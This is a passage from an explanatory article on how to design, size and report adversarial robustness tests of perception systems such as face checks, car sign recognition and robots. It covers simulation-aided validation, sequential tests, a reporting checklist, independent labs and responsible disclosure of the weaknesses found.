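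The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual runs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive a formula for it. With *n* paired runs, *k* extra simulated runs and a correlation of ρ between real and simulated results:

share of the variance removed = ρ² × *k* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

If simulated and real results have a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulation reduces the variance of the real-world estimate by at most a quarter. In one driving test the correlation was 0.995, and 138 real runs with 781 extra simulated ones were as informative as 807 real runs. For a four-legged robot the correlation was 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs saved almost no real ones. Badithela and colleagues saved 20% to 25% of real trials in their main tests, and describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

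Both methods assume that testers choose conditions at random from those the claim covers. Luo and colleagues admit that real test data often over-represents interesting or dangerous situations. Their method also estimates averages rather than rare failures. If the car never runs the line in the simulator or on the track, there is no correlation to use, and the carmaker must go back to counting real trials.

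### What each claim needs

Some claims need far more evidence than others.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A weakness exists | One success under the stated threat model, ideally repeated, with controls that rule out an ordinary error |
| Version B is better than version A | The same criterion, attempt limit and effort against both, with adaptive attacks prepared separately for each, and a difference larger than chance would explain |
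| This attack rarely works | Enough independent trials for the stated limit, and proof that the attack was properly made |
| The system is safe to deploy | Strong attacks of several kinds at system level, acceptable ordinary errors, an estimate of how often attacks will occur and what they will cost, and a plan for monitoring and updates |

A team that only wants to find weaknesses can change its method after every attempt and stop whenever it likes. But its attack success rate is then a poor measure of how safe the product is.

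Comparing versions often takes more trials than developers expect. If version A fails 20% of the time and version B 10%, a conventional test needs about 200 independent trials of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two versions that each survive 59 attacks may still differ, but the test provides no evidence of which is better.

A sequential test can reduce the number of trials. Snyder and colleagues set a maximum number of trials and an acceptable error rate before comparing two robot control programs. After each pair of trials, they either choose the better program or run another pair. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, they choose neither. Their method needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods. In *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), sequential tests of robots in simulation reached a decision, on average, well before the planned 1,000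 trials, and scores that gave partial credit reduced the number further. The carmaker could similarly record how far from the line the car stopped, which would show a version getting worse before it began to cross the line.

### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a test report should include and what a careful reader should conclude if an item is missing.

| Item | If it is missing |
|---|---|
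| Product version, threshold and other settings | The result may not apply to the product on sale |
| What the attacker knew, could touch and could spend | Stronger attackers may do much better |
| Success criterion, and whether it applies to one model or the whole product | Don't read the rate as a rate of accidents or fraud |
| Number of separate people or signs, and attempts on each | Don't rely on any margin of error based on the total number of attempts |
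| Results with no attack and with a harmless artefact | Some or all of the successes may be ordinary errors |
| Proof that the attacks were properly made | A low rate may reflect poor artefacts |
| Whether the attacks took account of the defence | A low rate applies only to attackers who don't know about it |
| The rate for each attack, and the share of targets on which any attack worked | The average may hide an attack that nearly always works |
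| Planned sample size, stopping rule and reasons for excluding data | The testers may have stopped, or dropped data, when it suited them |
| Who chose and ran the attacks, and what the developer knew beforehand | The developer may have prepared for these particular attacks |
| Attacks and conditions left out of the test | The result provides no evidence about them |

Omissions from a test report can bias the result in either direction. Leaving out the benign baseline usually makes a product look weaker than it is, while leaving out adaptive attacks makes it look stronger. A reader therefore can't correct for a poor report by adding a safety margin.

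Suppose a vendor advertises that its face check stopped 99.2% of 12,000 attacks, and gives no other details. If the test made 200 attempts against each of 60 people, the 96 successful attacks could all have been against one person, or they could have included at least one against every person. The vendor could settle this by also reporting how many people were successfully attacked at least once.

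Claims about how widely a result applies deserve the same scrutiny. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four. Since a brand may use different systems in different models, the estimate could easily be too high.

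Chouldechova and colleagues found that many published studies define their success rates ambiguously, and that the accompanying code often leaves out the calculation. They add that nobody can fix these problems later unless the testers logged detailed data. FIDO requires a log of every interaction with the product, including the time, the tester, the type of attempt, and the expected and actual outcomes. The log must also cover practice attempts, so testers can't quietly relabel a failed trial as practice.

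### Updates, independence and known tests

A new detector, camera, threshold or tracking rule can change the test result, so the developer should list in advance which changes require a full new test. For smaller updates, the developer can replay recorded attacks through the old and new versions. Suppose the new version fixes 12 failures in 300 recordings and introduces 10 others. The net improvement of two could easily be due to chance, but engineers should examine the 10 new failures.

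An adversarial print prepared for the old version of a model may fail on the new version simply because the model's internal parameters have changed. Testers need to prepare the attack again for the new version before they can say that version is more robust.

Frequent testing also creates more chances to pass by luck. If a company releases 12 versions a year, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and tests each with 59 fresh trials, the chance that at least one will pass with no failures is about 45%.

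Independent testers have less reason than the developer to hope for a good result. FIDO uses accredited laboratories, and when a vendor supplies its product as software for remote testing, only the laboratory has access to it during the test. The laboratory also keeps the detailed log, which FIDO can ask to see but the vendor doesn't receive. The developer should still explain its defence fully to the testers, because they can't design a good adaptive attack without knowing how the defence works.

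Developers can also tune a product to a known test. The bank could guard against this by giving the vendor half of its artefact types in advance and keeping the other half secret. If the vendor's product accepts one of 59 people with the known types and nine with the secret ones, the vendor has probably prepared for the test, although the secret types may just be harder to detect. Each time the vendor sees the results and adjusts the product, the secret set becomes a little more like a known one, so the bank needs to replace it regularly.

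### Telling the manufacturer, and telling everyone else

Testers who find a weakness have to decide whom to tell and how much to publish. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes the usual practice in computer security, which is to tell the affected parties first, wait a reasonable time, and then publish. In that study, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences and contacted the developers of all of them. The developers of twelve replied and confirmed the results, so disclosure also served as a check on the research.

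It can be hard to work out whom to tell about a weakness in a car. In *RollBack* (2022), a study of an attack on remote car keys, the researchers first contacted two makers of key fobs, although the weakness seemed to be in the receivers inside the cars. One of the companies, NXP, helped them reach the carmakers through Auto-ISAC, an industry group for sharing security information. A car's camera, the camera's recognition software and the car itself may also come from three different companies.

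Testing only public models doesn't show that any particular product is vulnerable. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested only public models, but its research team still informed Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi, and sent them a proposed way to detect the attack.

Studies differ in what they withhold. Wang and colleagues told all four manufacturers about their results and agreed not to identify the cars. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* comes with material for checking its analysis, but leaves out details that would make physical attacks easier to copy. *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff* (2026), a study of a brake controller's software, covers only flaws that a safety recall had already fixed. The researchers contacted the manufacturer before they began and again near the end, and informed the US and Canadian regulators.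 They published enough detail for others to confirm that an attacker could run code on the controller, but did not explain how to operate the brakes. By then, about 310,000 units had received the corrected software.

That compromise works well for a flaw with a known repair. A weakness in a perception model is harder to handle, because retraining may only partly fix it and the manufacturer then has to test the model again. The researchers may have to wait longer before publishing, or publish while some cars are still vulnerable.

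Withholding details protects drivers but makes results harder to check. FTE's developers reported that their sign-hiding attack worked on a production car, but they did not identify the car. The attack later failed on all four cars that Wang and colleagues tested. Nobody outside the two teams can tell whether the original car was among those four, so the results may conflict or may concern different cars. Wang and colleagues also anonymised their results, so outsiders will have similar trouble finding out whether the vulnerable car has improved.

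Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the pattern and the product's name to an independent laboratory, which could repeat the test and retest later versions of the product. They can also publish the outcome of every trial, along with the distance, light, speed and control results. These details would let other researchers check the success rate without helping anyone make the sign.
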